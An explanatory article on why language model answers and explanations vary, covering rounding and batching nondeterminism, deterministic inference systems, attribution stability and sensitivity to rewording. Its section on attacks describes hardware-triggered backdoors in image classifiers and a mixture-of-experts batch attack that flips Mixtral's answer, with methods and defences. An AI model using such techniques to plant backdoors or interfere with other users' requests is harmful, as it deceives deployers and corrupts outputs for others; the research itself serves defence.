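# Are language model outputs and explanations stable, and can they be attacked?

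## What does it mean for an answer or an explanation to be stable?

A large language model is a computer program that continues a piece of text called the prompt. People use these models to answer questions and sort documents, and they often want a reason along with the answer, such as which words in a loan application counted against the applicant. Both the answer and the reason can change even when the question stays the same. The stability of an answer or an explanation is how little it changes, on average, under a stated kind of variation. A model can give the same answer on every server but a different one after a single typing error, so calling a model stable means little without naming the kind of variation.

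### How a model produces an answer

Almost all current language models are Transformers, a neural network design that Google researchers published in 2017. A tokenizer first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands. The network holds a list of numbers for each token and recalculates these lists layer by layer. In every layer, an operation called attention adds information from earlier tokens to each token's list, with more weight on the earlier tokens that match it well. The last token's list comes to reflect the whole prompt in this way. The network then compares that list with a learned list for every token in the vocabulary, which gives each possible next token a score called a logit.

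The softmax function converts logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, give a toy example in which a customer-support system has four possible next tokens. The logits are 2.5 for looking up the order, 1.35 for escalating the case, 1.0 for asking a clarifying question and −1.0 for denying the request. The resulting probabilities are about 64, 20, 14 and 2 percent.

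The decoder is the part of the software that picks a token. Greedy decoding always takes the highest-scoring token, so here the model looks up the order every time. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so the model would do something else in roughly 36 runs out of 100. A setting called temperature divides the logits before the softmax. At 0.5 the top token's share rises to 87 percent, and at 2 it drops to 45 percent. A temperature of zero would mean dividing by zero, so software usually uses greedy decoding at that setting.

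The software then appends the selected token to the text and repeats the calculation for the next one. A different token early in an answer changes the input to every later step, so two runs that first differ at the tenth word may reach different conclusions.

Greedy decoding involves no chance, so the same weights (the numbers a model acquires in training), prompt and numerical conditions produce the same text. Determinism in the strict sense means that the same model, prompt and settings always produce the same output, bit for bit. Greedy decoding is vulnerable when the top two logits are nearly tied. In the toy case the leading logit is ahead by 1.15, and a disturbance has to close that gap before the choice changes. Had the top two logits been 2.500 and 2.499, rounding differences in the arithmetic might have been enough to change it. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*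 (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar effect with wording, where a small textual change can flip a label that lies near a decision boundary.

### What can vary while the question stays the same

Four things can vary, and it helps to keep them apart because the remedies differ.

Execution refers to the conditions under which the model runs: the type of processor, the precision of the arithmetic, and the other requests the server is handling at the same time. Providers process many users' prompts together in batches, and *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) describes how the same prompt can get different completions only because it was batched with different prompts.

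Changes in input wording include typing errors, synonyms, reordered phrases and a different order of options in a multiple-choice question. A reader would call the changed version the same question, but the tokenizer produces different tokens.

The surrounding context is everything else in the input, such as earlier turns of a conversation, documents fetched by a search tool, and instructions that the provider adds but the user doesn't see. Some of it changes daily. In *Dating the Model*, Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues (2026) varied only the date in the hidden instructions, across all of 2024, for nine open-weight models. The questions had nothing to do with dates, yet accuracy on multiple-choice tests differed by up to 6 percentage points between a model's best and worst dates. No date was consistently good across models. They also tested GPT-5.1 at temperature zero over one week in December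 2025, running every test twice a day. The two runs on any one day always scored the same, while scores on different days differed by up to 4 points, which suggests that the differences came from context rather than execution.

They compared several of these sources for Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The last column gives the standard deviation of accuracy divided by mean accuracy.

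| What changed | Settings tried | Variation in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Date in the hidden instructions | January 1 to December 31 | 0.78% |
| Wording of the hidden instructions | 6 versions | 0.78% |
| Order of the answer options | 5 random orders | 0.75% |
| Batch size | 1 to 128 | 0.61% |
| Numerical precision | 3 formats | 0.52% |
| Processor | 3 models | 0.48% |

The ranking is weak evidence because it comes from one small model on one test. Testing a year of dates also gives more chances for an outlier than testing three processors. Average accuracy can hide changes too, since it stays the same when a model gets one more question wrong and another right.

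The remaining source of variation is the trained copy of the model. Copies can have nearly the same average accuracy and still answer individual questions differently. Training involves random choices, such as the order of the examples, and a number called the seed fixes them. In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025) fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a classifier of the BERT generation, five times per task, changing only the seed. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, accuracy averaged 85 percent with a standard deviation of only 0.24 points, but two copies disagreed, on average, on about one question in nineteen. Among models trained from scratch, larger ones seem to vary less with the seed. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) found that the next-token probabilities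 of larger models converged again late in training, while those of smaller models never did. Users encounter this source of variation when a provider releases a new version of a model under the same name.

### Average case and worst case

Suppose a film review admits 1,000 different single-letter typing errors, and three of them turn a model's verdict from positive to negative. A random error then changes the answer 0.3 percent of the time, which most people would call stable. Someone who can pick the error will succeed every time. Both descriptions are correct, and they answer different questions:

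average-case change = mean of d(f(x), f(x′)) over x′ drawn at random from the permitted changes

worst-case change = maximum of d(f(x), f(x′)) over all permitted x′

Here x is the original input, x′ a changed version, f(x) the model's output and d a measure of how far two outputs differ. A small change to the input is called a perturbation. Stability depends on the average of d(f(x), f(x′)) across perturbations, while adversarial robustness depends on its maximum across the changes an attacker may make within stated limits. The smaller that maximum, the more robust the model. An adversarial attack searches for the maximum, which is why *Linking average- and worst-case perturbation robustness via class selectivity and dimensionality* (2020) describes robustness to attack as a worst-case measure. An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly and on purpose so that the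 output changes.

Good average stability gives little assurance about the worst case. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, started from the observation that classifiers of that period handled random noise fairly well but failed against chosen perturbations, and derived mathematical bounds for both. The same gap appears in small language models. Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Perturbations Propagate*, picked random token positions in Wikipedia passages. At each position they used the model's gradients, which estimate how fast its error grows as the input shifts, to shortlist 50 harmful replacements, then tried each and kept the most harmful one. As a control, they put random tokens in the same positions. The chosen tokens disrupted the output more than the random ones in all six models they tested (four versions of GPT-2 and two of Qwen2.5).

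Even this attack probably understates the worst case, because the positions were random and the search handled one token at a time. Although a successful attack proves a weakness, a failed attack may only mean that the search was poor.

Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, propose an intermediate standard that requires robustness to most perturbations instead of all, and they trained image classifiers to meet it. This standard may suit a system that faces careless users, but it protects less against a determined attacker, who needs to find only one perturbation that causes a failure.

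### Three families of explanation

An explanation can change while the answer stays the same, so explanations need their own measurements under both standards. What can be measured depends on the kind of explanation.

An attribution gives each input word a score for its influence on the output. Some methods delete or mask words and observe how the output changes. Others calculate the influence from the model's gradients, or fit a simple model that approximates the large one near a single input. Sun (2026) calls these highlight explanations in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, since users typically see them as highlighted words.

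*Explainability of Large Language Models* (Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes explanations of particular predictions from mechanistic interpretability, the study of a network's inner workings. Researchers in this field may look for a circuit, a small part of the network said to carry out a particular behaviour. They also commonly use a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite the model's internal activations as a few readable features.

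A self-explanation is the model's statement of why it gave an answer. It may come after the answer as a justification, or before it as a chain of thought, a series of written steps. Either way, the model generates it token by token, just as it generates the answer, so every source of variation in answers also affects self-explanations.

### Leave-one-out on a film review

The simplest attribution method is leave-one-out, which *Interpreting Neural Networks With Nearest Neighbors* (2018) credits to work by Li and colleagues from 2016. Delete one word, run the model again and see how much its confidence in the original answer falls:

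Imp(w) = P(answer | text) − P(answer | text without w)

Imp(w) is the importance of the word w, and P(answer | text) is the probability the model assigns to its original answer. The score is positive if the word supported the answer and negative if the word counted against it. Scoring every word in a text of n words takes n + 1 runs of the model and requires no access to its internals.

In an example with invented numbers, a model classifies the review "Slow but wonderful and moving" as positive with probability 0.92. If the writer mistypes "wonderful" as "wondreful", the model still classifies the review as positive, but with probability 0.78.

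| Word removed | P(positive), correct spelling | Imp | P(positive), with the error | Imp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| slow | 0.97 | −0.05 | 0.90 | −0.12 |
| but | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.75 | 0.03 |
| wonderful / wondreful | 0.65 | **0.27** | 0.65 | 0.13 |
| and | 0.91 | 0.01 | 0.77 | 0.01 |
| moving | 0.74 | 0.18 | 0.54 | **0.24** |

The spelling error changes the top word from "wonderful" to "moving". The value 0.65 appears twice because deleting the word leaves the same text whether or not it was misspelt. The misspelling split a familiar word into unfamiliar tokens that contributed less to the model's prediction, so the prediction depended more on the rest of the sentence. The label stayed the same, so a user who sees only the label won't notice any change, but a user who also sees the highlighted word will get a different reason for the same decision.

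This also happens in practice. In *Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe how auditors objected to BERT-type classifiers used in personnel and financial screening. The classifiers had met their accuracy thresholds, but the auditors objected because correcting a typo significantly changed the stated reason for a risk flag.

Leave-one-out is known to underrate redundant words. If two words each suffice for the answer, deleting either one alone changes little, so both score near zero. The basic formula also assumes a single label. *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?* (2026) extends it to whole responses by keeping the original response fixed, computing its average log-probability per token with and without a given prompt word, and taking the absolute difference. A word therefore counts as influential whether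 removing it makes the response more or less likely.

### Why a stable explanation can still be wrong

An explanation can be stable without being faithful, that is, without accurately reflecting what the model computed. *Issues with post-hoc counterfactual explanations* (Laugel, Lesot and colleagues, 2019) gives a simple example. A common stability measure compares an input with its neighbours and takes the largest ratio of the change in the explanation to the change in the input. A method that returns the same explanation for every input gets a perfect score of zero. For instance, a program that always named the first word of a review as the decisive one would be unaffected by typing errors later in the review, but its users would learn nothing about the model.

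Conversely, when a model behaves erratically and reaches its answers to neighbouring inputs in different ways, a faithful explanation has to be erratic too. Laugel and colleagues point out that a change in explanations may come from the explanation method or from the classifier, and that the stability measure cannot separate the two.

An explanation can be faithful without being stable. In the film review, both columns of scores correctly show what happens when each word is removed, and they differ because the model's behaviour differed. *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* (2024) nevertheless treats stability as a prerequisite for faithfulness, on the ground that an insufficiently stable explanation is unlikely to match the model's internal state. That is a reasonable rule of thumb where the model treats similar inputs alike, but not a general requirement.

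Researchers cannot settle such cases by measuring faithfulness directly, because nobody can observe a model's true reasons, so they rely on indirect tests. For attributions, Sun describes two common ones. The first deletes the highlighted words and checks whether confidence falls, and the second keeps only those words and checks whether the prediction stays the same. For self-explanations, one test inserts a word that changes the answer and checks whether the explanation mentions it. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes testing whether a self-explanation helps an observer predict the model's answers to related questions. These tests need not agree. When Sun and coauthors trained models to score better on one measure of chain-of-thought faithfulness, scores on other measures did not consistently improve.

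A partial remedy is to check whether the model's output changed before calling the explanation unstable. Zhang and colleagues do this by recounting changes of the top word only where the predicted label stayed the same. But this filter ignores changes in confidence. It would still count the misspelt film review as a case of unstable explanation, even though the model's confidence had dropped from 0.92 to 0.78.

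## Does the same prompt always give the same output?

The same prompt often produces different text even with greedy decoding, which always picks the highest-scoring token and so should give the same output every time. Computers round the result of almost every addition, and the rounding depends on the order in which they add the numbers. That order depends on how many other requests the server is handling. Occasionally the difference changes which token scores highest, and the rest of the text then differs too.

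### Rounding and the order of addition

Computers store most fractions as floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits. Suppose a computer keeps three. It adds 1230 and 23.4, gets 1253.4 and rounds this to 1250. It then adds another 23.4, gets 1273.4 and rounds to 1270. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 46.8 without rounding, then adds 1230, gets 1276.8 and rounds to 1280.

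(1230 + 23.4) + 23.4 → 1270

1230 + (23.4 + 23.4) → 1280

Ordinary addition is associative, which means that the grouping makes no difference. Floating-point addition is not.

Three digits is close to the precision many servers use. They run models in BF16, a 16-bit number format with between two and three decimal digits of precision, while the older 32-bit format, FP32, has about seven. In every layer of a Transformer, each number in a token's list comes from adding up hundreds or thousands of products. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post from the AI company Thinking Machines, Horace He shuffled and added eight numbers 10,000 times and got 102 different totals, although their true sum is zero.

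### Why server load changes the order

The operations that a language model needs to generate text almost never depend on timing, although timing is a common explanation for why outputs differ. That explanation assumes that a graphics processor (GPU), which performs thousands of additions at once, adds whichever partial result is ready first. Thinking Machines repeated one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU, and every result was identical down to the last bit.

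The order in which a GPU adds numbers can depend on the size of the batch. A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation, such as a matrix multiplication, and divides the work among the GPU's processors. The fastest way to divide it depends on how much work there is. *CORUN* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a kernel that adds four numbers, a, b, c and d, for each request. For one request, two processors share the work and compute (a + b) + (c + d). For four requests, each processor takes whole requests and adds from left to right, which gives ((a + b) + c) + d.

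With three-digit arithmetic, the sum of 1230, 23.4, 23.4 and 23.4 is 1300 when the request runs alone and 1290 when it runs with three others. The sums differ because the number of requests running together changes the order of addition, not because anything leaks from the other requests.

The server is therefore deterministic in the sense that the same set of requests would produce the same outputs. But a user controls only one of those requests and cannot see the rest, so to the user the output varies unpredictably.

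### How a rounding error becomes a different text

Most rounding differences have no visible effect, because greedy decoding depends only on which logit is highest. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) ran four open-weight models of 8 to 12 billion parameters on four types of processor, 50 times per setting, and recorded the probabilities instead of the text. The logits fluctuated by similar amounts everywhere, but the probabilities fluctuated noticeably only when they were between about 0.1 and 0.9.

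The softmax function explains the difference. When only two tokens compete, with logits z₁ and z₂, the probability of token 1 is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(z₁ − z₂))

and a small change in the gap z₁ − z₂ changes p by about p(1 − p) times that amount. If rounding shifts the gap by 0.01, a probability of 0.5 moves by 0.0025, while a probability of 0.99 moves by only 0.0001. Rounding can therefore reverse the top two tokens only where they are almost tied.

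*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows such a reversal. In one run, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75 percent and "have" 43.91 percent, so it wrote "know". In another run of the same prompt on a different setup, "have" was slightly ahead, at 46.65 percent to 46.64 percent for "know". The first pair of probabilities implies a logit gap of about 0.125. Neighbouring BF16 numbers between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart, so a single rounding step in one logit may have closed the gap.

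After such a reversal, the two texts diverge. Thinking Machines gave Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times with greedy decoding and generated 1,000 tokens each time. The first 102 tokens were the same in every answer. At the 103rd, 992 answers gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". More splits followed, resulting in 80 distinct texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times.

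Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) at Microsoft observed the same pattern across many prompts. In *LLM-42*, they ran 350 requests through Llama 3.1 8B, first one at a time and then in changing batches. The two versions of an answer often agreed for hundreds of tokens, and some agreed for all 512. After the first difference, most diverged again almost at once. A long answer is therefore more likely to change than a short one, because it has more chances for a near-tie.

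### How much test scores change

Yuan and colleagues measured the effect on accuracy by running four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with greedy decoding in 12 hardware settings. The settings varied the type of GPU (two types), the number of GPUs (two or four) and the batch size (8, 16 or 32). The table gives the standard deviation of accuracy across the settings, in percentage points, on AIME'24, a set of competition mathematics problems. FP16 is another 16-bit format, slightly more precise than BF16.

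| Model | BF16 | FP16 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 | 6.00 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 1.30 | 0 |

The two DeepSeek models vary more partly because they are reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer. The 9-point figure also partly reflects the small size of the test. AIME'24 has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points and the standard deviation is fewer than three problems. On MATH500, which has 500 problems, the same model's accuracy varied by about 1 point. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also found that batch size and processor had only small effects on multiple-choice questions, where the answers are short.

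The text can vary a great deal even when the score is steady. On MATH500, the first DeepSeek model's answers diverged at some point for over 90 percent of the problems in BF16, compared with 2.2 percent in FP32.

Yuan and colleagues attribute the order of addition to thread scheduling, meaning when the GPU runs each calculation. Thinking Machines quotes that passage as an example of the mistaken timing explanation. Both accounts start from rounding, so the disagreement is narrower than it looks. The experiments varied the type of GPU, the number of GPUs and the batch size, all of which change how kernels divide their sums, so timing need not have played any part. Hardware and batch size affect whether rounding differences occur, and precision affects how large they are.

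FP32 makes rounding differences so small that they rarely change which of two tokens ranks higher. It helps across different hardware, but it doesn't guarantee identical outputs, and it roughly doubles memory use and running time compared with BF16. Yuan and colleagues reduce the memory use with a method called LayerCast, which stores the weights in 16 bits and converts them to 32 bits just before each calculation. LayerCast used 34 percent less memory than full FP32, and fewer than 3.4 percent of answers diverged.

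Choosing a particular batch size is not a reliable fix, because larger batches made probabilities less stable in tests by Fu and colleagues but more stable in tests by Yuan and colleagues.

### Fixing the order of addition

The other remedy is to make every kernel add numbers in the same order at every batch size. Thinking Machines wrote such batch-invariant kernels for the three Transformer operations that involve long sums, and with them all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. These kernels are slower because a fixed order prevents them from dividing the work in the fastest way for each batch. In a test with the smaller Qwen3-8B, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version and 42 seconds after an improvement to the attention kernel.

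vLLM and SGLang, two widely used open-source programs for running language models on servers, now offer deterministic modes based on this idea. But batch size is only one of the things that a server varies. It may read a long prompt in one piece or in several. It may also reuse stored results from an earlier request that began with the same words.

Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, therefore define determinism for the whole system. They fix a configuration, which covers the weights, the number format and everything about the hardware and software that can affect a value. They then compare two requests that have the same prompt and the same sampler state, meaning the settings and random seed used to pick tokens. Each request produces a sequence of pairs, every pair consisting of the full set of logits and the chosen token. The system is deterministic if, for any two such requests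 in any two runs,

sequence 1 is a beginning of sequence 2, or sequence 2 is a beginning of sequence 1.

The sequences may differ in length because one run may have stopped earlier, but every bit must match up to the end of the shorter one. This condition is stricter than requiring the same text, since small differences in the logits usually leave the text unchanged. It also covers sampling at any temperature, because a program can reproduce its random draws from the same seed.

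Qin and colleagues tested vLLM and SGLang against this definition on one type of GPU. On Llama 3.1 8B, both of vLLM's batch-invariant setups passed every comparison, and so did one of SGLang's two deterministic setups. On Gemma 3 4B, all four setups failed in every category. The table shows how many pairs of logits matched for Gemma. FA3 and Triton are two implementations of attention.

| Setup | Different batches (296 pairs) | Prompt read in pieces (90) | Text read or generated (384) | Stored results reused (14) |
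|---|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM, default, FA3 | 70 | 0 | 5 | 3 |
| vLLM, batch-invariant, FA3 | 193 | 0 | 5 | 11 |
| vLLM, batch-invariant, Triton | 242 | 0 | 192 | 13 |
| SGLang, default, FA3 | 81 | 42 | 5 | 2 |
| SGLang, deterministic, FA3 | 206 | 70 | 5 | 10 |
| SGLang, deterministic, Triton | 256 | 70 | 3 | 9 |
| Vosti, Triton | 296 | 90 | 384 | 14 |

The column "Text read or generated" compares a token the model has just generated with the same token read as part of a longer prompt. Servers use different kernels for the two cases.

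This happens partly because some of Gemma's layers limit attention to a window of recent tokens. The FA3 kernel checks the longest text in the batch to determine whether it must enforce that window, and the result affects how it divides the sums. One user's long document can therefore change the rounding in another user's short request.

These failures are consistent with the developers' statements. vLLM's documentation, *Batch Invariance*, describes the feature as beta and lists Gemma 2 but not Gemma 3 among the models tested. It also notes that the developers left out the comparison of reading with generating for one Granite model with windowed attention.

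Qin and colleagues built Vosti, which uses one fixed set of kernels for each model and configuration. It comes with a computer-checked proof that neither batching nor stored results can change the logits. The proof relies on assumptions about the compiler and the GPU, and the system runs on a single GPU. Vosti passed all 5,488 comparisons across seven models. It generated text 1.4 to 3.2 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant mode, but was slower than SGLang's deterministic mode and both programs' default modes.

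### Cheaper routes to the same result

Batch-invariant kernels slow down every request in the batch, including those that don't need reproducible output. Gond and colleagues found that running SGLang in deterministic mode cut throughput, the number of tokens processed per second, by 24 to 36 percent. In another test, eleven requests ran together at 931 tokens per second. When one of them required a deterministic answer, the whole group slowed to 415 tokens per second.

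Their alternative, LLM-42, relies on reversals being rare. The server generates tokens in the ordinary fast way, then recalculates the last few dozen in a single pass that always has the same size, so the additions always happen in the same order. If the recalculation yields the same tokens, the server releases them to the user. If one differs, the server keeps the recalculated token, discards everything after it and continues from there. It also replaces the stored intermediate results with the recalculated ones, because a tiny error in them could affect later tokens.

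Checking known tokens is fast because the GPU can process them all at once. Even in the worst workload, with every request checked, the server redid only 11 percent of the tokens. In the test with eleven requests, LLM-42 reached 911 tokens per second. The server skips the check for requests that don't need deterministic output.

Zhao and colleagues' system, CoRun, prevents these differences from arising. Most standard kernels process every request in a batch the same way, so a request gets the same result in any position as long as the batch size stays the same. CoRun therefore reads each prompt on its own, then generates text in batches of exactly 256, filling unused places with dummy entries. On three large models, its throughput was 15 to 324 percent higher than that of vLLM's batch-invariant mode.

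The dummy entries waste computation when the server has few requests. With one active request and more than 64 places to fill, CoRun was slower than the batch-invariant mode. CoRun suits large jobs in which every answer must be reproducible, such as running a benchmark. LLM-42 suits mixed traffic in which few answers need to be reproducible. The direct test of CoRun's determinism was small, with 32 prompts per model and at most eight generated tokens each. For longer answers, the claim that CoRun is deterministic relies on a proof that assumes the kernels have certain properties.

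### What users of commercial services observe

Users of commercial services can't choose the kernels and often can't choose greedy decoding. According to *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), OpenAI's o-series and GPT-5 models do not support the temperature setting, and DeepSeek's reasoning model accepts it but it has no effect. Their outputs therefore vary because of deliberate sampling as well as rounding.

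The server computes log-probabilities, the logarithms of the token probabilities, before it picks a token, so they show the effect of rounding separately from the choice of token. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports that the values GPT-4.1 returned for the one-letter prompt "x" over two weeks fluctuated between identical requests.

*Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models* (Suzuki, 2026) provides the most detailed recent measurement. Suzuki sent 70 prompts to seven models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, each through two services, five times a day on two consecutive days. The temperature was set to zero wherever the service accepted it. Each prompt contained one requirement and public documents about a blood glucose meter. The model had to reply "Satisfied", "Not satisfied" or "Cannot determine", give a reason and quote its evidence.

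None of the 14 combinations of model and service reproduced all its outputs, and 12 changed the label on at least one prompt. Within a single day, each combination changed the label on between 0 and 18 of the 70 prompts, with GPT-6 Luna on Microsoft's Azure changing the most. Gemini 3.8 Flash gave the same labels in all five runs on each day, but a few labels differed between the two days, which a one-day test would have missed.

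One requirement called for at least two meters and at least ten measurements per glucose level on each meter. In five runs, Claude Opus 5.5 answered "Satisfied" once, "Not satisfied" once and "Cannot determine" three times. In the two runs with opposite answers, it had quoted different studies from the same document.

For most combinations, the cited evidence changed more often than the label. Claude Opus 5.5, accessed through Anthropic's own service, changed its label on 11 prompts but cited different passages on 23. An expert who checks the quoted passages may therefore see different evidence for the same label, depending on the run.

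Much of this variation probably comes from sampling, since eight of the combinations did not allow temperature zero and the four from Google accept the setting but ignore it. Only Claude Haiku 4.5 ran at temperature zero without extra reasoning. It still changed its label on 4 prompts and some part of its output on 31 through Anthropic's service, while the same version changed no labels and only 2 outputs through Amazon's. A model's name is therefore not enough to identify what a user has tested.

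Suzuki also ran an open-weight model, Gemma 4 31B, on a private server, with eight programs sending requests at once. With vLLM's batch-invariant mode on, all 350 outputs matched those from requests sent one at a time. With the mode off and everything else unchanged, the output varied on 58 of the 70 prompts and the label on 5. This is good evidence that batching caused the variation on that server. The job took 18 percent longer with the mode on.

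Even a deterministic language model can give different outputs if the steps that build its prompt vary. Many systems scan and search documents before building the prompt, and these steps often use neural networks too. When Suzuki ran text-recognition software without batch invariance on 16 documents at a time, the extracted text changed for 13 of 42 scanned documents.

### Attacks through the hardware and the batch

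The differences described so far are accidental, but an attacker may also be able to cause them deliberately. In *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors*, Möller, Imgrund and colleagues (2026) consider an attacker who can alter a model before others download it and wants it to misclassify a chosen image on one type of GPU but not another. A company might then test the model on cheap development machines, find nothing wrong and deploy it on more powerful hardware, where the error appears.

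They tested the attack on three image classifiers and five Nvidia GPU setups. For almost every pair of setups, it succeeded in more than 90 percent of attempts, and the altered models typically kept 99.8 percent of their original performance. It failed only where two setups gave bit-identical results, which left no difference to exploit. Higher precision makes accidental reversals rare, but the attack also worked in FP32 because the attacker had deliberately brought the image close to a tie between two labels. The success rate fell as the attacker chose more images, but it stayed above 50 percent for up to four.

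The defences varied in effectiveness:

- Adding noise to the input worked only above a certain strength.
- Changing the batch size stopped the attack in some cases and had almost no effect in others.
- Running part of the calculation at lower precision reduced the success rate to between 10 and 25 percent.
- A single step of further training on clean data left between 0 and 6 percent of the backdoors working, depending on the model.

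Möller and colleagues recommend further training for this reason. They tested the attack only on image classifiers, so their experiments don't show that it works on language models. Making each machine deterministic would not prevent the attack, because the altered model can give one answer every time on one type of GPU and a different answer every time on the other.

In a mixture-of-experts model, other users' requests can also affect the output independently of rounding. Each layer contains several sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. Some versions limit how many tokens an expert may process per batch. When an expert is full, further tokens skip it or go to another, so one user's tokens can change which experts process another user's tokens.

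Hayes, Shumailov and Yona (2024) showed in *Buffer Overflow in Mixture of Experts* that the other prompts in a batch can change a model's answer. They gave the open-weight model Mixtral-8×7B the prompt "1+1=" in a batch of eight and searched for seven other prompts that would disturb the answer. The most probable next token changed from "2" to "1".

The researchers themselves call this a toy demonstration. By default, Mixtral doesn't limit how many tokens each expert can take, so they added a limit, one tight enough to harm longer texts as well. The attacker also controlled every other prompt in the batch and their order, and could see the model's logits. The correct answer started with only a narrow lead, with a probability of about 26 percent against 20. The attack failed when each expert could take at least half of the tokens in the batch, and also when the prompts were put in random order.

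Batch-invariant kernels alone would not remove this kind of interference, because the model performs a different calculation rather than the same one in a different order. Qin and colleagues note that extending Vosti to mixture-of-experts models would require routing each request independently of the others.

### Repeatable answers can still be fragile or wrong

Qin and colleagues point out that a program that returns the same meaningless token for every prompt is perfectly deterministic. Their proof covers only repeatability, not whether the system computes what the model's designers intended. Even a flawless implementation will repeat the model's own mistakes. Suzuki likewise measured only whether assessments stayed the same, not whether they were right.

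Deterministic inference doesn't remove near-ties between possible continuations. With batch-invariant kernels, everyone who asks about Feynman gets the same wording of the birthplace, but two continuations are still almost equally likely at that point. A small change in the prompt could change which one is chosen, and so could a new type of GPU, since none of these systems guarantees the same bits on different hardware. Repeated runs on an ordinary server reveal some of these near-ties, and voting over repeated samples makes use of them. A deterministic server returns the same text on every run, so the text alone doesn't show where they are.

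A deterministic server makes it easier to tell whether rewording a question changed the answer. If its configuration is fixed, one run of each version is enough to show that the new wording changed the output. On an ordinary server, the same wording can produce different answers, so a tester has to run both versions many times to find out whether the wording was responsible.

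## Does the answer survive rewording, typing errors and longer conversations?

Rewording a question usually changes a language model's average accuracy by only a few percentage points, but it can change many individual answers, because gains on some questions offset losses on others. Accuracy falls much more when one request is spread over several messages, and newer models have only partly fixed this. These effects come from ordinary variation, not from deliberate attempts to cause errors.

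### Accuracy and agreement

Researchers measure the effect of wording in two main ways. One is to try several prompts on the same test and report the spread of accuracy, such as the gap between the best and worst prompts. The other is to count how often two prompts lead to the same answer to a test question.

Suppose two prompts each score 90 percent on a test of 100 questions, so each produces ten wrong answers. If both produce the same wrong answers to the same ten questions, they agree on the whole test. If the errors fall on different questions, the prompts disagree on 20. The spread of accuracy is zero in both cases. For two prompts with accuracies a₁ and a₂, on questions with one correct answer,

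|a₁ − a₂| ≤ share of items with different answers ≤ (1 − a₁) + (1 − a₂)

At least one of two different answers to a question must be wrong, so two prompts that each score 90 percent can disagree on at most 20 percent of questions. If both score 98 percent, the limit is 4 percent. A model that gets nearly every question right will therefore show little disagreement, even though it may be sensitive to wording on harder questions.

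### Rewording questions that need a written answer

*Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) measured both quantities for 13 models, the strongest of which was GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1-mini wrote several paraphrases of each question. The researchers dropped any that shared 80 percent or more of their words with the original or failed either of two automatic checks of meaning. The 13 models then answered every remaining version with greedy decoding.

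The table shows some of the results in percent. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, and TruthfulQA contains questions that invite common misconceptions. "Majority" is the most frequent result across all versions of a question.

| Model and test | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, majority | Original differs from majority | Any two versions differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, GSM8K | 94.0 | 93.6 | 3.1 | 15.1 |
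| Qwen3 32B, GSM8K | 94.2 | 92.4 | 4.1 | 16.5 |
| Qwen3 0.6B, GSM8K | 62.7 | 60.3 | 17.7 | 47.6 |
| GPT-4.1, TruthfulQA | 76.3 | 75.1 | 9.1 | 21.0 |
| Qwen3 1.7B, TruthfulQA | 16.9 | 16.9 | 23.1 | 39.2 |

The last row is the clearest case of hidden change, because accuracy stayed exactly the same while the result changed on almost a quarter of the questions. Some of those changes may be less serious than they sound. The graders labelled each TruthfulQA answer correct, incorrect or not attempted, so a switch from a wrong answer to no answer counts as a change.

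Faulty paraphrases probably account for part of the disagreement. On GSM8K, every model's average accuracy over all versions was 3 to 6 points lower than its accuracy on the originals. A few paraphrases that had lost a necessary detail would produce this pattern. When people checked about 1,250 pairs for equivalence, agreement was 92 to 98 percent, so some pairs may not have been equivalent. Such errors would affect the last column most, because one bad paraphrase is enough to make a question count as unstable.

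Greedy decoding on an ordinary server also gives slightly different outputs when the same prompt is repeated. Nicholson (2026), in *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, compared repetition with rewording at temperature zero by dividing the number of distinct texts by the number of runs. For GPT-4o-mini, the fraction was 0.24 when the prompt stayed the same and 0.57 when it was reworded with synonyms and small rephrasings. For Llama 3.1 8B, it rose from 0.09 to 0.27. Rewording therefore changed the text more than repetition did, but Nicholson counted every difference in wording, even harmless ones.

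A model can correctly answer many of the questions it gets wrong if they are worded differently. Faghih and colleagues found that in some cases a model could answer another 30 percent of the questions correctly in at least one version. They interpret this as a sign that the model has the knowledge but does not reliably retrieve it. Lucky guesses also contribute, since each extra version gives the model another attempt.

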